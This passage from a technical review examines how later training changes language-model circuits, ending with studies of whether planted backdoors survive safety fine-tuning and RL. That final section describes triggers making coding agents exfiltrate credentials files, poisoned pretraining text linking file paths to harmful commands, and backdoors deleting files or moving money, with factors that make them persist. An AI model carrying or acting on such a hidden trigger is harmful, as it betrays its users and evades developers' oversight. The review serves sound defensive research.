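It is also unclear how much these mechanisms matter in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation and measured how efficiently copies of them learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it less efficiently, the two smallest after one rotation and an 83-million-parameter model after seven. Dormant units were among several things that accompanied the decline, but the researchers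 found no single cause. In the continual-learning experiments of *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), accuracy was 27 to 33 per cent when fewer than about 8 per cent of units were dead, and 20 per cent or lower when more than a quarter were. The correlation between the share of dead units and accuracy was −0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

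### Absence from the data is not absence of gradient

It is tempting to conclude that training on English leaves a model's Korean alone. But the last step of a language model involves every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers w, and its score is the dot product of w with the model's internal state h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of the others. The gradient for the output embedding of token t is

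(p − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and p·h if it is not

where p is the probability that the model gives to t. A token that never appears in the new data always receives p·h, which lowers its score. The gradient may be minute, but it keeps pushing the same way, and Adam turns it into a step of nearly full size. A token's input embedding, the list of numbers by which the model reads it, receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text.

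In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park trained six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, with no replay, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting in five of the models, without reducing how much Korean they learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4 to 12 per cent, and freezing input embeddings made almost no difference. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its chosen learning rate, but at a lower rate, freezing the small-gradient output-embedding weights removed 69 per cent of its forgetting.

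Further tests support the proposed mechanism. In the models with separate input and output embeddings, 35 to 51 per cent of the input-embedding weights never received a gradient, while every output-embedding weight did. Turning off weight decay made no clear difference. Raising Adam's ε slows updates to weights with very small gradients. Raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters.

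The effect depends on the new data's vocabulary. Pythia-410M's loss on the old text rose by 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The increase was larger when more of the old text consisted of tokens that were rare in the new data, though a higher learning rate inflates the Korean figure. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3 per cent, while freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 28 to 40 per cent.

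A circuit can therefore lie dormant and unchanged while training lowers the scores of the tokens it needs for its output. Ruscio and colleagues saw a similar gap between a model's ability to distinguish between old answers and its tendency to output them. In all 18 of their runs, the two old answers together lost probability to other tokens, but in 16 the model got better at distinguishing between them. In three Pythia runs, the model stopped giving correct old answers, but it still ranked the right one above the wrong one 63 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

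If a steady push on absent tokens fully explained both studies' results, current and stored gradients should act in the same direction, but Ruscio and colleagues found that they opposed each other. They measured this across all weights during 128 updates on one-word answers, a very different setting from training on 40 million tokens of Korean, and neither study tests the other's explanation.

The damage is also hard to undo. Han and colleagues found that absent tokens' output embeddings had moved mostly in one shared direction, but reversing that movement after training recovered less than 5 per cent of the forgetting. Removing the rest of the movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, which suggests that it had been compensating for the shared movement. A dormant circuit may therefore come to depend on changes that training made to other weights, even if its own weights never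 changed.

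## What fine-tuning does to existing mechanisms

Fine-tuning consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, and the rules for a single update aren't enough to predict what the whole run will do to a circuit. Two early studies found that fine-tuning mostly reuses the mechanisms that pretraining built, but several later ones describe circuits that training rewires or overwrites. The researchers disagree partly because they trained their models on different kinds of task and partly because they counted different things as change.

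### Wrappers and revived capabilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some without training, using Tracr, a tool that translates a short program, such as one that counts how often a letter appears in a string, into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar, each starting with tokens that indicate the task.

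Jain and colleagues divide each input into an instruction, which picks out the task, and the data to which the task applies. They say a model has the capability if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout of the activations at some layer gives the right answer. A model that outputs the wrong count can therefore still be capable of counting, if the right count can be read from an earlier layer. Because such probes can mislead on their own, they also use other tests.

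In the main experiment, the model learned during pretraining to count mostly *a*'s, and fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*'s. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one. The added step is a wrapper, like the weight *u* in the two-weight example. Jain and colleagues call the old capability "weakly relevant" here because this method fails on strings that don't have exactly one more *b* than *a*. A capability is "strongly relevant" if it helps the model answer correctly across the whole new task, as when the model has already practised counting *b*'s.

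If fine-tuning has only added a wrapper, deleting the wrapper should bring the old ability back. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most reduced the loss on counting *a*'s. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate with a weakly relevant capability, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and correspondingly reduced performance on the new one. Some improvement was expected, since the search selected neurons for this effect. But deleting 15 neurons could hardly create a counting mechanism, so most of the old one must still have been there.

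Retraining gave more mixed results. After 10,000 updates on counting *b*'s, models with a strongly relevant capability relearned to count *a*'s within 100 to 1,000 updates, while those with a weakly relevant capability needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b*'s but not *a*'s needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The models with a weakly relevant capability needed only about a third fewer updates than the comparison model, so in their case the pruning result is the better evidence for a wrapper.

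The researchers also tested small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same rate as a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 updates, the two models wrote twists in 56 and 44 per cent of stories, compared with 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 updates, the control had caught up. The other four fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories before retraining, so their quick recovery is weaker evidence of a hidden capability.

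Tests like these are necessary because one can always divide a fine-tuned model into an old part and a new part on paper. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, write the output of each layer as

f_tuned(x) = f_pretrained(x) + [f_tuned(x) − f_pretrained(x)]

where x is the signal that enters the layer. Making the bracketed term larger or smaller changes the model's behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, for example, increasing it by 25 per cent raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. But the equation would also hold if fine-tuning had replaced every circuit in the model. It measures how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer, and cannot show that an old mechanism survives underneath.

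### A circuit that improved through unrelated training

Prakash and colleagues looked for reuse in a full-sized language model. They gave Llama-7B a list of the contents of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. The model answered 66 per cent of these questions correctly, against 14 per cent for guessing. Two versions given further training on arithmetic scored 82 per cent, although the task involves no arithmetic. Vicuna, a version trained on users' conversations with chatbots, scored 67 per cent.

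The circuit in the original model has 72 attention heads in four groups. "Structure readers" gather information about each part of the list, and "position detectors" use it to work out the right object's position in the list. "Position transmitters" carry that position to the end of the prompt, where "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy its name. The same 72 heads, run alone in Vicuna, reproduced 97 per cent of the model's accuracy. In the arithmetic models they reproduced 89 and 88 per cent, while random sets of heads of the same size scored almost nothing. Only one of the two arithmetic models was trained with LoRA, so LoRA's frozen weights cannot explain the result.

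When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Copying the value fetchers' activations from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the arithmetic model's level. Fine-tuning had evidently improved the signal these heads produce, and the original network could use the improved signal without adjustment.

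This is strong evidence of reuse, but it covers only one task, which the model could already do fairly well. The fine-tuning data also did not require different answers to questions about boxes, so nothing in the data directly favored changing the circuit.

### Rewired connections in arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that developers usually fine-tune a model on something it does badly. They fine-tuned three open models on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. Depending on the task, Pythia-1.4B answered 10 to 47 per cent of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, and 70 to 99 per cent afterwards with the largest of the standard LoRA settings.

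The researchers extracted a circuit at each checkpoint and computed a change rate:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (sₜ / S₀)

Here sₜ is the number of nodes (or edges) that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and n is the number of such steps. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The pattern held when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They concluded that fine-tuning creates new circuits, mainly by changing the connections between existing components.

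Some of this difference comes from how changes are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so if training replaces nine of a head's ten edges, the measured change is large for edges but zero for nodes. The formula also adds up successive changes, so an edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts twice, even though the circuit ends as it began. Some of the turnover must also be search error of the kind Méloux and colleagues measured in unchanged models.

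Still, search error is unlikely to explain all the changes, because they became smaller as accuracy levelled off, and a constant error would have kept producing them. Wang and colleagues also used their measurements to improve training, by giving more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This gave 82.7 per cent accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose five layers at random and 78.4 per cent with ordinary LoRA. They also used a higher learning rate in the selected layers, which may explain part of the gain over ordinary LoRA.

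If a model gets 10 per cent of sums right before fine-tuning, a faithful circuit for its behaviour reproduces mostly wrong answers. The circuit may recognise numbers and the format of the question without being able to add. The edges that fine-tuning replaced may not have been part of a working method for addition, so their loss does not show that fine-tuning destroys working mechanisms. Fine-tuning more likely built a method the model had lacked, largely from components it already had.

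The results of Prakash and colleagues would also look different under a measure of overlap. If a 72-head circuit grows into a 175-head circuit that contains it, the Jaccard index is 72/175, or 0.41. The old heads alone still recovered nearly nine tenths of the performance, but the index by itself might suggest that fine-tuning had replaced most of the circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits they found afresh at each checkpoint. Testing whether the original circuit survived would require running it by itself in the final model.

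### Facts and concepts in continual pretraining

In continual pretraining, developers resume training a model to predict the next token on new documents, usually to update its knowledge. Two studies from January 2026 tracked circuits during this process.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three models on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they asked the models ten questions about each of 100 people and places. The average score of OLMo 7B rose from 41 to 45 per cent after two epochs of ordinary LoRA training, then fell to 35 per cent by the tenth. Its loss on the training text fell throughout, while its average score on two tests of unrelated skills dropped from 64 to 56 per cent.

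To explain such losses, Mousavi and colleagues traced the circuit that the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, uses to complete prompts of the form "The name of the current head of state of [country]". Most of the original edges left the circuit during the first epoch, and its overlap with the original circuit continued to fall. They conclude that training keeps rewriting the pathways for factual recall, so new facts form briefly and are then overwritten.

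Their own functional test makes this doubtful. When they ran the original circuit's edges at successive checkpoints, it performed best in the last epochs, so the old pathway still worked even though the search no longer selected most of it. Makou and colleagues also found low overlap with intact function in circuits for copying. Llama 1B is also an odd choice for studying the cause of forgetting, because its average score on the questions was 40 per cent after both four and ten epochs. It kept gaining some facts and losing others, but a circuit for heads of state cannot explain losses on other subjects.

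The test set also contains only 16 countries, and three of the expected answers are presidents (of the United States, Poland and Ireland) who took office after the researchers downloaded the training pages on 2 January 2025. A longer run, in which the same model trained on the main pages for 100 epochs, gives better evidence of real loss. Its score peaked at 37 to 38 per cent in epochs three to five, then settled at 20 to 23 per cent, below the 30 per cent it had scored before this training. The circuit analysis does not cover that run.

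In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 1,000 ordinary concepts, such as "dog", to avoid uncertainty about what the models already knew. They trained models on statements about the concepts' properties and relations, then trained the same models on biographies. They defined each concept's circuit as a set of high-scoring edges that preserved at least 70 per cent of the model's performance.

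While GPT-2 Large was learning the concepts, their circuits quickly became denser, containing more of the possible connections between their nodes. Density levelled off after about five epochs. During training on the biographies, it rose briefly, fell, and levelled off again. The circuits thus lost some connections but did not vanish, though density alone does not indicate whether the remaining connections were the original ones.

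Concepts with denser circuits gained more during learning and lost more afterwards, with rank correlations of about 0.45 for each. Yao and colleagues see a trade-off here between strong learning and later stability. The way they define the two quantities produces some of this trade-off by itself. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the model's score for the right answer before learning, after learning and after the biographies. Then

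learning = s₁ − s₀ and forgetting = s₁ − s₂

and a high s₁ raises both. Suppose one concept goes from 4 to 12 and back to 6, and another from 4 to 8 and back to 5. The first has lost twice as much but still ends ahead. Greater forgetting in this sense does not mean that less of the concept survives.

A further experiment suggests that a model can perform poorly after continual pretraining yet retain much of its earlier knowledge. After GPT-2 Large learned a set of recent facts and then trained on biographies, it answered only 1.9 per cent of questions about the facts correctly. When the second stage also replayed a random 10 per cent of the earlier material, accuracy was 60.9 per cent. Choosing the concepts with the densest circuits for replay raised it to 69.2 per cent. If the questions are spread evenly across the facts, the replayed facts can account for only about ten points of these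 scores, so replaying a few facts must have protected many others, either by preserving something they all depend on or by stopping the model from learning to suppress them. Retraining the model that had no replay, as Jain and colleagues did with theirs, would help show whether it had lost the facts.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training discussed so far teaches the model to predict given text. In RL the model trains on its own outputs, and there is good evidence that this causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, using both RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with dozens of settings for each. At the same accuracy on the new task, SFT had lowered scores on unrelated tests, while RL had left them almost unchanged.

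The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability the original model assigns to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and large if the trained model has become unlikely to give answers that the original was likely to give.

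A small image network shows why RL keeps the KL divergence low. The network is given a handwritten digit, and if the digit is even, any even answer counts as correct. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it gives 60 per cent probability to "4", 18 per cent to "8", 2 per cent to "2" and 20 per cent to odd digits. RL rewards every even answer, so the network can reach a perfect score by moving the 20 per cent onto even answers that were already likely. If the SFT label is "2", almost all the probability has to move. In this experiment the KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing, whichever method had trained it. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent.

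RL's advantage depends on the answers used for training rather than on the algorithm itself. SFT forgot even less than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, and SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. It seems plausible that training on answers a model can already produce strengthens the circuits that produce them, while unfamiliar answers require new circuits, but these experiments measured only behaviour.

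In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits after SFT and RL, using the same Qwen model and science questions from the same collection. To find a circuit, they searched for a small set of attention heads whose activations, when replaced with those from an altered question, would switch the model to that question's answer. The original model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. The circuit after SFT included 52 per cent of those 297 heads, and the circuit after RL included 68 per cent.

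These circuits cover about half the model, so even unrelated ones would share many heads. A random set of heads the size of the SFT circuit would contain 46 per cent of the original circuit's heads on average, and one the size of the RL circuit would contain 51 per cent. After SFT, retention is about a ninth of the way from chance to complete, and after RL about a third. RL still preserves more of the original circuit than SFT does, but chance alone would produce most of the overlap after SFT.

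It is also unclear in what sense RL "kept" the heads, because the RL run started from the SFT model. If the SFT circuit had 52 per cent of the original heads and the RL circuit had 68 per cent, then nearly 50 heads left the circuit and came back. RL may have restored their function, or they may have worked throughout but ranked too low in the search to be included after SFT. Some of the difference may also be search error. Running the original circuit by itself in the SFT model would help to separate these possibilities. The paper's plot of retention during training also shows both methods starting from 100 per cent, which would fit an RL run that began from the original model rather than the procedure the paper describes.

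The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding RL after SFT, not of replacing SFT with RL. It also covers only the attention heads of one model. The circuits it examines are for the new science questions, not for common-sense reasoning or programming, the abilities whose loss the researchers wanted to explain.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model had the larger KL divergence even though it forgot less. This appears to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but both results could be right, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring divergence on the tests of old skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

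Preserving a mechanism is not always desirable, and RL can make a bad one more influential. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt hints at the wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

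The heads came from pretraining. Copying the original model's query and output weights for these heads into a fine-tuned model barely changed how often it followed hints. Copied heads still receive signals from the fine-tuned layers around them, so the result shows only that changes to those weights do not explain the difference between the models. Most of the original models looked resistant to hints in chat format because they could hardly answer questions in that format, but they followed hints readily in plain text. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, none containing a hint, the original Llama-3.1-8B followed hints in chats as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads accounted for 54 to 73 per cent of the resulting changes in its answers.

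A final stage of RL then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. For one kind of hint, the swap moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. In one of the two model families, swapping some random sets of layers had a similar effect, apparently because they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. New random sets that avoided such layers moved the models less than 30 per cent of the way. In this case, fine-tuning kept the mechanism but changed when and how strongly it operates.

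### When training reuses a circuit and when it replaces it

The studies differ most clearly in how well the model could do the task before fine-tuning. Llama-7B could already keep track of boxes, and the original models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments followed hints, but Pythia could do little of the arithmetic that Wang and colleagues taught it. Comparisons across studies are weak evidence because the studies differ in many other ways, but Jain and colleagues varied prior practice within one experiment. Models that had often counted *b*'s in pretraining lost less of their ability to count *a*'s during fine-tuning and recovered it faster.

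An earlier skill helps only if the new task can use it. GPT-2 Large had learned its recent facts before it saw the biographies, but its accuracy still collapsed. When an earlier skill is useful, training may shape the new circuit around it. Yao and colleagues taught models one kind of relation, such as what a thing can do, before another, such as what category it belongs to. The more the earlier training helped, the less the resulting circuit resembled one formed without it (rank correlation −0.76).

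Fine-tuning is more likely to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Linear probes could recover the old count almost as well as before, except when the rate was higher and the capability was only weakly relevant. In the compiled models, attention moved away from the old letter only at the higher rate, and only when the data lacked the regularity that made counting the old letter useful. Mousavi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained the two Llama models at ten times OLMo's learning rate, and the Llama models' scores on unrelated skills fell by 24 and 28 percentage points, compared with 8 for OLMo. The models differ in other ways, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gap.

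Training length is a less reliable guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. A few hundred examples were enough to make hint-following appear in chats, and in both the arithmetic and the Wikipedia studies the circuits changed most near the start. But in the 100-epoch run, factual recall collapsed even though the training loss had already levelled off, so a stable loss does not guarantee that learned abilities will persist.

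Training on similar data can protect a circuit or damage it. Replaying old examples protects it, as the first-order rule predicts, but data that are only similar may require the same components to produce different answers. When Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large a concept together with its 100 closest relatives, the model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when the concept was taught with the 100 least related ones. The circuits of related concepts also overlapped more. Gradient compatibility is therefore a better guide than resemblance between datasets. Mousavi and colleagues trained OLMo on newer versions of pages it had seen in pretraining, and its unrelated skills still declined. With a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, its score on those skills fell only from 64 to 62 per cent, but its score on the Wikipedia questions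 rose only from 41 to 43 per cent.

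## Whether trigger-dependent behaviour survives later training

In most fine-tuning experiments, the new data activate at least part of the old circuit, so the gradient can act on it directly. A dormant circuit should be more likely to survive, because a connection that carries no signal receives no gradient. But it is hard to find one to study, because nobody can be sure that a large collection of text contains nothing that activates, say, a model's knowledge of chess.

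Backdoors avoid this difficulty because researchers choose the trigger and can keep it out of all later training data. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoor behaviour can survive safety training, as Huang, Puri and colleagues recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how much of it survives and under what conditions.

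### Why a missing trigger gives only partial protection

A backdoor needs a part that detects the trigger and a part that produces the response. Ordinary data may not activate the detector, but it often activates the part that produces the response. For example, an agent that leaks a file when a certain marker appears probably writes the harmful command with much the same circuits it uses for harmless ones, and further training keeps adjusting those circuits.

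Adding a third weight to the earlier two-weight model shows the effect:

y = w(u·x1 + v·x2)

Let x1 be the ordinary input and x2 the trigger, and let all three weights start at 1. The model then trains only on the ordinary input, (1, 0), with target 0.25. The weight v gets no gradient because x2 is zero. The gradients for u and w are equal, so both shrink together until each is 0.5 and their product is 0.25. The trigger alone, (0, 1), now gives an output of w·v = 0.5 instead of 1, even though v has not changed.

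The triggered response can also weaken if its words are missing from the new data, because training keeps lowering the scores of absent tokens, as Han and colleagues found.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, give a similar explanation. Without the trigger, only the new task shapes the gradient, and a change of subject can shift the internal representations that the link between trigger and response depends on. They planted an ordinary backdoor in a language model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, and fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced its attack success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, common types of backdoor lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness.

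Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to poor alignment between the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor, which had a cosine similarity of 0.20. A positive similarity should strengthen the backdoor under the first-order rule. But they took the gradients with respect to the last layer's activations, not the weights, so this value does not test the rule directly.

### Coding agents after SFT and RL

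*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit files and run commands to fix software bugs. In the backdoored models, a trigger in a code comment made the agent send a credentials file to an outsider. The researchers then trained these models as an unsuspecting developer might. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing bugs, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded the model for fixing bugs itself. Neither stage contained the trigger.

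| Model size (parameters) | ASR after planting | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. SFT removed most of the behaviour, and RL left the rest roughly unchanged. The agents never sent the file on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

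The results were less consistent when the marker appeared as early as possible in the agent's work. After SFT, the 3-billion-parameter model never responded to it and the 7-billion model did so on 2 inputs. In the 30-billion model, ASR rose from 6 to 12 per cent during RL, which could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the data for the different stages overlapped slightly, the 7-billion model's ASR for early markers rose from 51 to 70 per cent during RL. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused these increases.

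The RL stage may have changed the weights too little to disturb what was left of the backdoor. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the one used in SFT, and it ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 SFT updates. The result therefore doesn't show that RL is inherently less disruptive to backdoors than SFT.

SFT may not have fully removed the backdoor because the training data were repetitive. Its 3,000 updates went through the 5,000 records almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20 to 17 per cent, but 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records then lowered it to 2 per cent. Once a model fits its examples closely, the gradient is small, so the weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks barely change. However, the new records were of failed attempts to fix faults, which may also have contributed to the drop.

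### Strength and gradient compatibility

To find out why some backdoors last longer, Zhan and colleagues measured two properties before SFT. Write O for the loss on triggered inputs, where the "right" answer is the planted one, and N for the loss on the new data. Then

strength = −log(O + ε)

compatibility = (∇O · ∇N) / |∇O|

where ε is a tiny constant. Strength says more than ASR does, because the loss can go on falling after the ASR has reached 100 per cent. A strength of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00005. Compatibility is the dot product from the first-order rule, divided by the size of the backdoor's gradient. If it is negative, the first update of SFT should weaken the backdoor.

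The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 23 per cent and the strongest up to 95 per cent. Among variants of similar strength, higher compatibility generally went with higher ASR, though not at every step. The researchers could not vary strength and compatibility entirely independently. They also measured compatibility on the same data they later used for SFT, which someone trying to predict whether a backdoor will survive would not usually have.

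The three models in the table fit the same pattern. All three had negative compatibility and lost most of the behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the most of it, and had the least negative compatibility and the greatest strength (10.9, compared with 10.0 for the 30-billion model and 9.5 for the 3-billion model). Three models are far too few to confirm a rule, but they show that the largest model does not always have the most durable backdoor.

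Compatibility is a property of the starting weights, so it can change during training. It is a little surprising that it helped predict the outcome of 3,000 updates, given how badly first-order predictions of forgetting did in Su and Zhang's experiments. It may have worked here because ranking variants of one model is easier than predicting the size of a loss.

### Backdoors learned during pretraining

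The agents learned their backdoors during brief training just before SFT. A behaviour learned during pretraining might be better integrated with the rest of what the model has learned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more pretraining on clean text would gradually remove such a backdoor. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and added examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When the ASR was close to 100 per cent, they removed these examples and continued pretraining for at least 1,700 steps.

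The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly during later training, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, even though every version started with nearly the same ASR. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single decay rate would not describe both. Souly and colleagues compared only three versions and declined to say which feature of the data made a backdoor last.

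They also called the existing evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages. To address this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. In each 100-billion-token corpus, 0.1 per cent of the text linked a trigger to a harmful command. The models then went through clean SFT, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and RL, and became agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

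One trigger was a family of ordinary-looking file paths. Counting a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, the trigger's ASR in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 per cent after SFT, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after RL. On a single attempt, the rates were 48.7, 48.3 and 50.9 per cent. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text worked as well as those that had, so the model had learned a general pattern that persisted through the later stages. On comparable prompts without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

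The RL stage here had a learning rate 40 times the highest that Zhan and colleagues used, so it is a somewhat better test of whether RL removes backdoors, though it covered only 200 tasks. The effect of SFT is harder to judge because there is no earlier peak to compare with. Immediately after pretraining, the model produced the command on only 3.8 per cent of single attempts, apparently because it had not yet learned the conversation format. The behaviour appeared after SFT taught it that format, but SFT could also have damaged the link between trigger and command.

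Smaller models showed the behaviour much less. After RL, the ASR over 32 attempts was 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, with three runs ranging from 24 to 84 per cent, and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. On single attempts it was 10.9 and 0.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The smaller models may instead never have learned it as well. The rates after pretraining were too low to tell which explanation is right.

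The other trigger, a string of characters that does not occur in normal text, was far less effective. In the 4-billion model, its ASR at the three stages was 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent over 32 attempts, and about 2 per cent on single attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the command, a success rate of 1.8 per cent per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 attempts on about 44 per cent of prompts. The observed figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

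The form of the poisoned text mattered even more. The results above come from documents that described the link in ordinary prose. When the documents contained example dialogues instead, the backdoor was almost absent. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the file paths on 3.2 per cent of prompts over 32 attempts, and the two smaller models on 0.3 per cent or fewer. Hu and colleagues propose that clean dialogues overwrite a learned pattern of reply but do not contradict a stated fact. Because SFT consists largely of replies, this would fit the idea that a circuit is most likely to survive when the new data do not activate it. But the dialogue-based backdoors were just as rare straight after pretraining, so some of them may never have formed.

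### When a model learns a second backdoor

A backdoored model may later be trained on data that contain another backdoor, rather than on clean data. Huang and colleagues trained one backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter model, then added a second with a different trigger and action. They were testing a defence in which a developer who suspects a hidden backdoor plants a known one, then removes the known one through further training. The triggers included the user's location and the language of a request. The actions, carried out in a simulated office or bank, included deleting a file and transferring money.

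The model also learned to announce each trigger before acting on it, for example by stating that it had detected a particular type of location. Huang and colleagues could therefore measure recognition of the trigger separately from the action. Of 115 experiments, the new backdoor failed to take hold in 15. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Fate of the original backdoor | Response to its trigger | Experiments |
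|---|---|---|
| Erased | Action on under 5% of inputs, and announcement on under half | 56 |
| Rerouted | Action on at most 5% of inputs, but announcement on at least half | 19 |
| Partly kept | Between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Fully kept | Action on at least half of inputs | 15 |

The label "rerouted" fits only 8 of the 19 cases well, those in which the original trigger set off the new action on at least half of the inputs. In the other 11, the model usually still announced the trigger but seldom performed the original action, and it performed the new one less than half the time. Some runs in the "erased" group also produced the new action in response to the original trigger, so 56 per cent overstates how often the whole mechanism disappeared.

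The result depended on whether the two triggers were of the same type. When both were locations or both were languages, the original backdoor was never fully kept. Among the rerouted cases, the original trigger came to produce the new action in 6 of 10 pairs of the same type but only 2 of 9 pairs of different types. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, and Huang and colleagues think the new training replaced the action that followed it. If so, the original backdoor was not fully dormant during the new training, because the new examples activated its link from announcement to action even though its trigger was absent.

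In about half of the new examples, the model responds to a trigger by mentioning it and then departing from the user's request. The rest were ordinary tasks with no trigger. The examples with a trigger resemble the original backdoor far more than typical fine-tuning data would, so the rate of erasure is weak evidence of what a typical dataset would do. Separating the effect of the new backdoor from that of further training in general would require a comparison with training on the same amount of ordinary data.

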